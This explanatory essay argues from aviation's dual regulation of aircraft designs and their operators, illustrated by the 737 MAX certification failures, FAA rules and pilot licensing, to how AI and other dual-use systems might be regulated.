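# Regulating both the design and the operator: what aviation safety offers the regulation of AI and other dual-use systems

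## The argument and the terms it uses

Aviation law regulates both aircraft and the people who fly them. A government authority must approve the design of a new airliner before it may carry passengers, and the authority also licenses pilots and supervises airlines. Legislators began building this system within a generation of the first powered flight. The reasoning behind it is general, and some people now apply it to other powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI).

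It has four steps:

1. A powerful system can cause a disaster in four ways: someone uses it maliciously, someone runs it negligently, its design is flawed, or its design makes misuse easy.
2. Different safeguards stop each of these.
3. Some of the safeguards lie with the maker of the system and some with its operator.
4. A regulator that deals with only one of the two therefore leaves some of the causes untouched.

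*Design* here means everything the maker decides before the system is used: the structure, the software, the controls, the warnings and the built-in limits. A badly worded warning is a design flaw, just as a weak wing is. The *operator* is whoever runs the system. An airliner has two operators in this sense, and a failure by either can cause a crash. The pilot flies the aircraft, while the airline chooses and trains the pilot, sets the schedule and oversees maintenance.

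### The four causes

A car is enough to illustrate all of them.

- *Malicious operation* is use by someone who intends the harm, such as a driver who steers a perfectly sound car into a crowd.
- *Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a competent operator would take, without any intent to harm, as when a driver reads messages at the wheel and hits the car in front.
- A *design flaw* is a fault in the design that can cause harm even when the operator acts properly: the brakes fail in heavy rain under a careful driver.
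- A *design that makes misuse easy* works as built, but it invites error or puts few obstacles in the way of harmful use. The brake and accelerator pedals feel alike and sit too close together, or anyone can start the car without a key.

The last of these is the least familiar, because the accidents it produces look like the driver's fault. A forum essay, *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, lists as its first principle that "user errors" are often design problems. One way to tell the two apart is to compare errors across drivers and car models. If a single driver keeps pressing the wrong pedal, the problem is probably the driver. But if well-trained drivers across the country keep doing it in one model and hardly ever in another, the pedal design is probably to blame, and fining the drivers will do little to prevent the errors.

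These are kinds of cause and not kinds of disaster. A single crash can have more than one of them behind it.

### What each safeguard can reach

The second step is easy to accept for cars, because regulators can't learn from a factory brake test whether the buyer drinks, or from a driving test how the brakes will behave after five years. Other industries divide the work in the same way. *Mission critical* (2023), a policy briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, used a table to match types of harm from AI with the tools that regulators use against similar harms elsewhere. Regulators guard against accidental harm from medicines by requiring evidence of safety and efficacy before anyone may sell the drug. They guard against the misuse of financial services for money laundering by requiring banks to monitor and report on transactions under "Know Your Customer"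 rules. The Institute offered the table as an illustration and did not judge how well the measures work, so it is evidence only that regulators have used different tools.

The banking example also complicates the third step, because the wrongdoer is the customer but the duty falls on the firm that provides the service. Car makers similarly fit immobilisers against thieves, or limiters that stop reckless drivers from going above a set speed. Conversely, good training can partly make up for awkward controls. So the fault and the safeguard need not lie on the same side. A critic could argue that if makers can build in protection against bad drivers, a regulator might get everything it wants from makers alone.

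The argument holds only if design and operation each carry risks that regulating the other cannot cover. This is plainly true of aircraft. Even a careful pilot cannot discover from the cockpit that an engineer miscalculated the strength of a part, and a manufacturer cannot know whether the crew slept last night or whether the airline skipped an inspection three years after delivery. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes air transport as a system of three independent parties (regulators, airlines and manufacturers) that fails unless all three do their jobs properly. In that account, approval of the aircraft is only the first stage. The airline must then prove to the regulator that it has competent crews and programmes for maintenance and inspection, and an airline pilot at the time needed two months on average to qualify on a new model. The account describes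 how the parts fit together but does not measure how much each contributes to safety.

Regulators also have to check designs and operators by different methods. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), a paper on testing AI for safety-critical uses, notes that certifiers judge human operators by examinations, hours of experience and continued checks on fitness for duty. It would be impractical to test every pilot as thoroughly as engineers test an aircraft, but pilots differ from one another, so they are less likely to all fail in the same way. Copies of a design are identical, so one thorough investigation covers them all, but they also share any flaw it misses.

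Even if all four steps hold, they don't show that an untouched cause is a serious one. A cause that almost never produces a disaster may not be worth a regulator's time, and how much each cause matters is a factual question that has to be settled separately for each technology. The argument also doesn't establish what form the rules should take. Approval in advance, inspection during use and lawsuits after the event are all ways of acting on a maker or an operator, and they differ a good deal in cost and effect.

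### Dual use, catastrophe, safety and security

A *dual-use* system has both beneficial uses and uses that can do serious harm. The harm must be serious, because almost anything can do some harm in the wrong hands. An airliner, for example, carries families on holiday but can also be used as a weapon. A regulator cannot ban such a system without losing the benefit, and would be just as wrong to approve it as harmless.

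*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event that harms so many people, or does such lasting damage, that nobody can repair the harm afterwards. There is no agreed minimum number of deaths. An airliner crash can kill several hundred people, while some of the dangers that people attribute to future AI systems would involve millions. Aviation authorities have learned a great deal by investigating crashes and then changing the rules. This method is tolerable when each crash, though terrible, leaves the rest of society intact. It becomes harder to justify as the possible disaster gets larger, because the regulator has to wait for the first one before learning from it.

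Engineers use *safety* narrowly to mean protection against accidents, and *security* to mean protection against attacks. Negligence and design flaws are safety problems, while malicious operation is a security problem. A design that makes misuse easy can be either a safety problem, like confusing pedals, or a security problem, like a car that starts without a key. An engineer can estimate from tests how often a metal part will crack, and the estimate stays good because inspection doesn't change how the metal behaves. Attackers, however, will look for whatever the inspectors left out. Measures that improve safety can also weaken security, and vice versa. For example, a fire exit that opens at a push helps people escape, but it also makes it easier for someone inside to let in a burglar.

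### Aircraft and pilots under the same law

The United States began regulating both the design and the operator early. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's regulator of American civil aviation, industry leaders urged federal action because they believed the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without it. The *Air Commerce Act of 1926*, which Congress passed that May, made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for rating aircraft for airworthiness (their fitness for safe flight) and, in the next clause, for periodically examining and rating "airmen".

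For aircraft, the Secretary could demand full details of the design, the calculations behind it, and the materials and methods of construction, and could order periodic examination of aircraft in service. He could also accept reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturers or owners in place of an examination by his own staff, so the federal system let industry do part of the checking from the start. For operators, the term "airman" covered pilots, mechanics, and the people in charge of inspection and repair. Flying without an aircraft certificate and serving without an airman certificate were separate violations, each with a civil penalty of $500.

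Congress also addressed malice. Pilots then navigated by lights on the ground, and anyone who displayed a false light with intent to interfere with air navigation faced a fine of up to $5,000 or up to five years in prison. The Act has no separate provision for designs that invite error. Standards addressing such designs developed as engineers learned more about how pilots and aircraft behave together. Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, cites a Pentagon standard on flying qualities, which specifies how an aircraft must behave both by itself and with a human at the controls.

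The 1926 system had large gaps. Congress required registration only for flights in interstate or foreign air commerce, and the certificate requirements applied to registered and foreign aircraft. A pilot who flew an unregistered aircraft outside that commerce had to obey the federal traffic rules but needed no federal certificate. Still, the two-part structure lasted. The *Civil Air Regulations* (1938) had one part for airplane airworthiness and another for the rating of pilots. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson later described planes under the resulting system as moving "subject to federal inspection, in the hands of federally certified personnel". Corwin's *The Case for Federal Preemption of the Negligence Standard of Care* quotes the passage.

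International law also regulates both aircraft and crew. A 1919 treaty on air navigation, signed in Paris, already had an annex on operating crew. Its successor, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually known as the Chicago Convention, still governs civil flying between countries. Article 31 requires every aircraft in international navigation to have a certificate of airworthiness, and Article 32 requires its pilot and other operating crew to have licences. Each state must recognise the others' certificates and licences if they meet common minimum standards. If an aircraft or crew member falls short of an international standard, a list of the shortcomings must accompany the certificate or licence, and that aircraft or crew member may not fly internationally without permission from the state they enter.

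The signatories left the technical standards out of the 1944 text and gave the task of setting them to a new body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which publishes its standards as annexes to the treaty. ICAO's *Annex 1*, on the licensing of personnel, dates from April 1948, and its *Annex 8*, on airworthiness, from March 1949. ICAO's *The Convention on International Civil Aviation Annexes 1 to 18* also lists separate annexes for the operation of aircraft (Annex 6) and security (Annex 17).

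The Chicago Convention's drafters knew that they were dealing with a dual-use technology, though they did not use the term. The treaty's first sentence states that civil aviation can help to create friendship among nations and that "its abuse can become a threat to the general security". Article 4, headed "Misuse of civil aviation", commits each state not to use civil aviation for purposes at odds with the treaty's aims. This commitment binds governments but does not directly address a hijacker or a pilot who means to crash.

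### Why the argument matters now

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that governments regulate AI on the model of agencies such as the FAA. He wrote that the best analogy for AI at its present stage is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". This description covers both makers and operators, but the safety rules he proposes, such as compulsory testing before release, apply almost entirely to the companies that build the models.

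Amodei did not always want such binding rules. He says that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too poorly understood for anyone to write good legislation about them, so he preferred laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures. He changed his mind once frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, turned out to pose dangers to cybersecurity. He also thinks the analogy with aviation has a limit, because the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airliners and threaten humanity rather than just public safety. Stricter measures might then be necessary, in his view.

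Amodei has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated. He heads Anthropic, which builds and sells frontier models. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and said it intended to put substantial money behind the proposal. Testing requirements would impose costs on both Anthropic and its competitors, and a large company can usually bear such costs more easily than a small one, so his support for regulation should not count as a simple sacrifice of self-interest. This doesn't make his argument wrong, and the aviation leaders of the 1920s also had commercial reasons for wanting federal rules.

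Others hold that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. They can point out that one model may draft birthday greetings for one customer and screen job applicants for another, with very different consequences if it goes wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute agrees that many of AI's risks come from how a specific system functions in its setting rather than from the capabilities of the underlying model, but it wants regulators to have powers over developers as well. The disagreement is about the third step of the argument, and about whether a model has dangerous properties of its own, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, that its developer is better placed to control than the people who later put it to use.

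## Design flaws: how a type of aircraft is approved for flight

Regulators try to catch design flaws mainly through the *type certificate*, which approves a design rather than a single aircraft. A manufacturer may build thousands of aircraft under one certificate.

### The steps of certification

In the United States, a manufacturer first applies to the FAA, and the two settle the *certification basis*, the list of rules that the design must meet. For an airliner, most of these are in Part 25 of the FAA's regulations, which covers large "transport category" airplanes. If the design has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA adds *special conditions*, which are extra rules for that design alone. It can also exempt the manufacturer from a rule, or accept a different solution that gives an "equivalent level of safety". For example, the FAA used special conditions and findings of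 equivalent safety when its written rules fell behind new flight control technology, according to *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the agency's notice introducing the current rule on aircraft systems. For some aircraft, the FAA can also assemble a certification basis from several existing sets of standards, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains.

The manufacturer must then prove that the design meets each rule. It does the calculations and tests itself, and the FAA reviews them. For example, the manufacturer may use calculations, wind tunnel models, vibration tests on the ground and test flights to rule out flutter, a vibration that can build up until it breaks a wing. Once the FAA accepts the evidence, it issues the type certificate.

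*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a View from the Wing blog post on the certification system, describes two further approvals that connect the approved design to the aircraft built from it. A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can repeatedly build aircraft that match the design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual finished aircraft matches it and is safe to operate.

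After an aircraft enters service, the FAA can respond to a dangerous fault by issuing an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order that applies to every aircraft with the fault. The usual test, which the FAA (2026) repeated in a proposed directive in February, is whether the unsafe condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. Many directives order an inspection or a repair, but some change what the crew does. ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, lists examples of both from a single day in July. The FAA proposed a one-time check of helicopter couplings for cracks, and it ordered operators of certain Boeing airplanes to add checklists to the flight manual for use when particular circuit breakers trip. So the regulator may deal with a design weakness after approval by giving the operator something extra to do.

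Europe has its own regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and its own standards for large aircraft, called CS-25. EASA can validate an American type certificate, but where its standards differ from Part 25, the manufacturer must satisfy both or get an exception from one of them. Manufacturers dislike this duplication. When the FAA proposed its 2024 rule, nearly every organisation that commented asked for wording closer to EASA's.

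### How rare a failure must be

Part 25 has detailed rules for particular parts of an aircraft and one general rule, section 25.1309, for its equipment and systems. To comply with section 25.1309, engineers consider each function of a system and ask what would happen if it stopped working or operated when it should not. They call each outcome a *failure condition* and classify it by severity. The more severe the outcome, the rarer it must be. The regulation defines the classes, and the numerical limits on probability come from the FAA's compliance guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

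| Class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | May be "probable" | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | "Remote" | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied upon, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | "Extremely remote" | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
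| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | About 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) |

The regulation describes an extremely improbable failure condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of the type. A rough calculation shows why a probability of one in a billion per flight hour fits that description. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours before they retire, the fleet flies 300 million hours. A failure with that probability would occur 0.3 times on average, so the most likely number of occurrences is zero.

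However, the limit applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with a hundred possible catastrophic failures, all exactly at the limit, would have a combined rate of one per ten million flight hours. Regulators originally set the limit by dividing a total of that size by about a hundred, their guess at the number of such conditions on an airliner.

The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines. It began using them in 1982, when aircraft systems had become too complex to judge one component at a time, and it still regards a satisfactory number as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. Engineers can't directly test a claim that something will happen once in a billion hours, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. They calculate the number by multiplying the failure rates of smaller parts, so its accuracy depends on the assumptions behind the calculation.

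This is a good reason for the other half of the rule, which has no number in it and requires that no single failure result in a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA tells designers to assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to make sure the aircraft survives. It allows exceptions only in narrow cases, such as a theoretical failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen.

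The analysis covers only accidents. The FAA's guidance includes lightning, ice and bird strikes among the outside events that engineers must consider, but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts.

### One sensor, then two

Suppose that a sensor fails on average once in 100,000 flight hours, a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour (an illustrative figure). Suppose also that a false reading makes an automatic system push the aircraft's nose down, and the aircraft crashes.

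With one sensor, the probability of a crash is 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about thirty crashes a year. A better sensor wouldn't solve the problem, because the design would still violate the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

Now the designer adds another sensor and makes the system switch itself off whenever the two disagree. A false command then requires both sensors to fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability is

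10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion, ten times better than the limit. Two quite ordinary sensors have achieved what no single sensor could plausibly achieve. (The design also has to be safe with the system switched off, since that will happen fairly often.)

The multiplication is only valid if the failure of one sensor doesn't make a failure of the other more likely. Suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as ice, a manufacturing fault in the batch, or a mechanic who fits both wrongly. The two sensors then fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁵ × 1/100 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is a thousand times the earlier result and a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit of one in a billion, the designer would have to show that shared causes account for no more than about one failure in 10,000. The FAA's guidance is stricter still. It counts any set of failures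 that the manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure, so a design doesn't comply if a shared cause can bring the aircraft down, however improbable that cause is.

Hidden failures also make the calculation wrong. Suppose the extra sensor is a backup that takes over when the main one fails, nothing alerts the crew if the backup stops working, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. At a randomly chosen moment, the chance that the backup has already failed is about 0.5%. The probability of losing both sensors is then 10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or fifty times the limit. Mechanics would need to check the backup roughly every 20 hours to reduce this to one in a billion. These faults, which engineers call *latent failures*, are one reason a type certificate can include compulsory maintenance tasks for the airline.

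This requires measured failure rates, which engineers have for sensors and valves but nobody yet has for AI models. It also requires the manufacturer to classify each failure correctly, which Boeing failed to do with the 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the MAX, the twelfth derivative, by amending the existing type certificate. Most of what follows comes from two official documents. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the result of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) is a narrower technical report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate.

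The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during development that these engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When the measured angle of attack was too high, it tilted the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

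The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either was enough to make MCAS push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The rules allow a "major" failure to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours and to result from a single fault, so the one-sensor design in the example above would pass. If the failure were classified as "catastrophic", the design would exceed the allowed failure rate by a factor of 10,000 and violate the ban on single failures.

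The classification depended on how Boeing expected pilots to react. Boeing assumed that they would notice the nose dropping, the controls growing heavier and a wheel beside them turning as the stabilizer moved. It expected them to recognise a *runaway stabilizer*, a known fault for which pilots memorise a procedure, and to switch off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with the assumption in FAA guidance that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls.

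Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator, but the test was too easy because it reproduced the stabilizer's movement without the fault that would cause it. In a real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit. A real crew would therefore have to diagnose several problems at once instead of one. When Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 to improve the aircraft's behaviour at low speed, it repeated the simulator assessment and kept the same classification. Yet the House committee's report describes a ten-second test scenario in which a Boeing test pilot found the outcome "catastrophic".

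Boeing relied on pilots to deal quickly with a system that most of them had never heard of. According to the committee, Boeing removed references to MCAS from pilots' materials and rejected the idea of an indicator light for it. The company also set a design objective that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. The aviation magazine Flying reported that Boeing provided no specific training on MCAS because it expected an MCAS failure to look like an ordinary runaway stabilizer. In addition, an alert meant to warn crews when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed didn't work on many of the aircraft.

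On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker went off as the aircraft left the ground. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected it and MCAS activated again, a cycle that repeated more than twenty times in the last six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

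After this crash the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive reminding crews of the procedure, but let the MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, the reading from the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew discussed the cutout switches that disconnect the electric motor and appears to have used them, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that someone had turned the motor back on by about half a minute before the end, when MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. Regulators then grounded the MAX.

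One crew handled the fault, but that does not show that any competent crew would have. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, different pilots in the same aircraft faced the same false reading, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. Even they switched the motor back on once, and the problem returned before they turned the motor off for good. The NTSB compared this flight with the two that crashed and found that the pilots responded differently on each, and never in the way that Boeing had assumed. It added that it was not judging the pilots in the two crashes. Certification should depend on what ordinary trained crews will do in a noisy and confusing cockpit, so a failure that only some of them survive does not belong in the "major" class.

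So the FAA's approval of the design depended on a prediction about the operator. If pilots had reacted as Boeing expected, one sensor might have been enough. They didn't, which left the design without the protection that the rules require against a catastrophic failure.

### Delegation

The FAA didn't check all of Boeing's work itself. Under *delegation*, it lets some of a manufacturer's employees make approval findings on its behalf, much as the 1926 Act allowed the government to accept reports from manufacturers' employees. Boeing has a unit that does this work. Its members represent the FAA when they do it, although Boeing pays their salaries. The usual defence of delegation is that the manufacturer has the expertise. View from the Wing reports that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. An agency of that size couldn't redo Boeing's analysis,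 and it would have trouble hiring enough people who could.

The drawback is a conflict of interest. The House committee blamed the crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and on regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. The committee also found that Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

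The committee's conclusions deserve some caution, as only one party's staff wrote the report. But the NTSB's report independently supports the technical findings about the false assumptions, the incomplete simulator test and the resulting classification. It doesn't establish how much delegation contributed. The assumptions about pilots were consistent with the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer who followed that guidance might have accepted them too. The committee drew a similar lesson when Boeing and the FAA both claimed that the certification had complied with the regulations. It argued that if a type of aircraft that complied could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself needed repair.

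### What changed after the crashes

Boeing's redesign of MCAS applied the same principle as the two-sensor example. The FAA's deputy administrator told Congress in 2019 that the new version would compare readings from both sensors and would not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more (Air101, 2019). After activating once, it could not activate again until the fault had cleared completely. The MAX returned to service in November 2020.

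In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose details of safety-critical systems to the FAA and gives the agency a say over which employees may serve in a manufacturer's delegated unit. Section 115 deals with the kind of assumption behind MCAS, and the FAA's 2024 guidance following it puts more emphasis on clearly documenting technical details, failure modes and how quickly pilots are likely to respond to them. This makes a doubtful assumption easier for a reviewer to find. But the guidance is voluntary, and a manufacturer can document an assumption thoroughly and still be wrong about how people behave.

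The FAA then rewrote section 25.1309, effective September 2024. The older text, which LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces, required that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be extremely improbable, but left the ban on single failures to other rules and guidance. The new text includes that ban and also limits combinations of two failures when one may stay hidden for more than a flight. The chance that a hidden failure is already present must generally not exceed 1 in 1,000. Aircraft systems must give crews the information they need in time to act on it, and designers must minimise the crew errors that controls and displays could cause.

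Advisory groups had worked on parts of this rule since the 1990s, and one recommended a consistent set of requirements in 2010, so the rule was not mainly a response to the MAX. EASA adopted criteria for hidden failures in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA. Unlike EASA's version, the FAA's does not require a manufacturer to eliminate a hidden failure if the system would still meet the limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions with that failure already present.

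The 2024 rule would not by itself have stopped the original MCAS, because its ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, and Boeing had classified an MCAS malfunction as "major". A manufacturer that makes the same mistake about pilots today can still classify such a malfunction as "major" and rely on a single sensor. Preventing this requires better evidence about how pilots respond, which the NTSB asked for in 2019. Its seven recommendations included that manufacturers should consider the combined effect of all the alerts a failure can set off, and that the FAA should develop "robust tools and methods" for checking assumptions about pilots' responses.

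More recent proposals aim mostly to speed up approval. On June 26, 2026, the FAA published proposed amendments to Part 25, titled "Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization", which it describes as "both deregulatory and relieving". They would write frequently used special conditions and exemptions into the ordinary rules, so that manufacturers and officials don't have to negotiate them again for each design. The agency expects this to cut costs and time while maintaining or increasing safety. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists the main changes, which concern cabin interiors, emergency lighting, oxygen outlets and engine controls. One change would protect against crew error by requiring propeller aircraft to have a means of stopping pilots from moving a power lever below flight idle in the air, unless the FAA had certified the aircraft for it. The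 FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026) gives September 24 as the extended deadline for comments.

Politicians want certification to go faster still. A draft bill from Rep. Nehls's office (2026) would have the FAA set standard expected timelines for each milestone in type certification, including its own response times. On October 1 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for quicker approvals and cited international competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). The case for some of this is reasonable. When the FAA has issued a special condition many times in much the same form, the condition no longer addresses anything new, and working on it leaves officials less time to examine a new system like MCAS.

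Critics say the proposal doesn't address the real problem. AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal* reports that safety advocates and some former regulators blame the MAX's problems on the way the FAA delegated oversight to Boeing employees, rather than on the rules. The rules were probably also at fault, given what FAA guidance said about pilots' reactions. Still, none of the changes AVweb lists concerns delegation or the evidence a manufacturer needs for its assumptions about crews.

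Boeing has recovered some of the authority it lost. The FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 after production defects. FAA officials tried to return this job to Boeing in August 2023, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections. In a more careful attempt from September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) saw comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates. It gave the job back to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft on July 20, 2026.

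That comparison is decent evidence that Boeing's inspectors can tell whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design. But the MAX aircraft that crashed had a flaw in the approved design, and comparing certificates on the production line can't show whether Boeing's staff would now judge a new design more strictly.

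## Negligence: how pilots and airlines are licensed and supervised

A type certificate covers the aircraft but not who flies it. Regulators therefore have separate rules for pilots and for the airlines that employ them. They use both sets of rules mainly to address negligence, although much of what they catch is closer to poor skill or tiredness than to carelessness.

### Licensing the pilot

American pilots move up through grades of licence, which the FAA calls certificates. A private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flying experience and may carry friends but not paying customers. A commercial pilot may fly for pay and usually needs 250 hours. To get the top grade, the airline transport pilot (ATP) certificate, a pilot must normally have 1,500 hours, be at least 23, and pass a written test and a flight test. Pilots also need a *type rating*, a separate qualification for each model, to fly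 jets and large aircraft. Airline pilots usually earn theirs in a simulator.

An airline captain must also hold a first-class medical certificate and renew it every year, or every six months from age 40. First officers (the second pilots) may hold a second-class certificate on most flights. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) kept this lower standard because a stricter one could have removed experienced first officers without making flights correspondingly safer. Medical examiners depend partly on what pilots tell them, which is a serious weakness if a pilot hides an illness.

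On the traditional schedule, an airline captain has a check or a simulator session every six months, and a first officer has one at least once a year. The FAA can also re-examine a pilot whose competence it doubts, and it can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate. The pilot can appeal a suspension or revocation to the NTSB. In choosing a penalty, the FAA considers whether the violation was deliberate, how experienced the pilot is and how much danger the pilot should have foreseen, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

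### Supervising the airline

An airline needs its own operating certificate. To get one, it shows the FAA its manuals, its training and maintenance programmes and the managers who will run them, and then demonstrates that they work in practice. FAA inspectors assigned to the airline monitor it afterwards. Passengers may not know which company they are relying on. Colgan Air, for example, flew as "Continental Connection" for Continental Airlines, but each company had its own certificate and FAA oversight team.

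The airline must also keep its crews within *duty-time limits*. Under the rules for passenger airlines since 2014, a crew of two may fly at most eight or nine hours in a duty period, depending on when they start, and must have ten hours of rest first. Every airline now needs a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding hazards in its own operation, judging how serious they are, acting on them and checking that the action worked. Inspectors can visit only a few flights, so the FAA wants the airline to look for problems on all of them.

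The two layers overlap in training. Most of the people who test airline pilots work for the airline, with FAA approval. This is another form of delegation, and it has a similar conflict of interest, because the airline loses money when a pilot fails.

Some of this training teaches teamwork rather than flying skill. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* traces it to a 1978 flight from Denver that ran out of fuel and crashed in a Portland suburb, killing ten people, after the crew failed to make clear to the captain how little fuel was left. Airlines then developed *crew resource management*, which teaches junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen.

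### Reports in return for leniency

Checks and inspections miss most everyday mistakes. A pilot who misreads an altitude and corrects it a minute later may be the only person who knows, and has a reason to keep quiet if the regulator punishes mistakes. The FAA therefore began a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon arranged for the reports to go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

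NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. It stamps the date on the strip of the form that identifies the reporter and returns the strip without keeping a copy, so the pilot has proof of having reported and NASA has no name to disclose. The FAA states that nobody has breached this confidentiality under NASA's management.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use a report as evidence against anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the certificate, provided that:

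- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate";
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

So a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose can't escape a penalty by reporting it to NASA. Careless violations are harder to judge. Rotor & Wing International describes a 1982 court decision, *Ferguson v. NTSB*, as the longtime "gold standard" on what "inadvertent" means. The court distinguished a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude after misreading the instruments from one who chose not to look at them. Only the first pilot's mistake is inadvertent, even though the second may not have meant to fly at the wrong altitude either.

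Airlines have similar schemes for their own staff. The FAA's policy, set out in *AC 120-66C*, is to forgo enforcement when a company finds, discloses and promptly corrects its own violation.

The FAA gives up some deterrence under these schemes. This is probably worthwhile for unintentional mistakes, because the threat of a fine does little to prevent them, while a report may reveal a confusing chart or procedure that would mislead the next crew too. It would not be worthwhile for deliberate violations, which penalties can deter. The FAA also can't tell from the reports how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary.

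### Colgan Air flight 3407

On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400 turboprop crashed into a house while approaching Buffalo, New York. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died. The NTSB found that both pilots held the proper certificates and qualifications, that the aircraft met the rules for certification, equipment and maintenance, and that nothing on it had failed before the impact.

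The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) reconstructs the last minute. The captain reduced power to slow down for landing, and neither pilot noticed that the speed was falling too far. It dropped from about 180 knots to 131 in roughly half a minute, and the stick shaker, a stall warning, went off. Pilots should respond by lowering the nose and adding power. The captain added some power but pulled the nose up, which stalled the wing. A second device, the stick pusher, then automatically pushed the nose down, and he pulled against it. The first officer retracted the flaps without being asked, against company procedure. The aircraft hit the house 27 seconds after the first warning.

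The stick shaker's warning had come early because the crew had set a switch for icing conditions, which makes the shaker activate at a higher speed, but had chosen a landing speed for a wing without ice. Colgan's procedures didn't require them to compare the switch setting with the landing speed. The pilots had also been chatting about matters unrelated to the flight while below 10,000 feet, where the rules forbid it.

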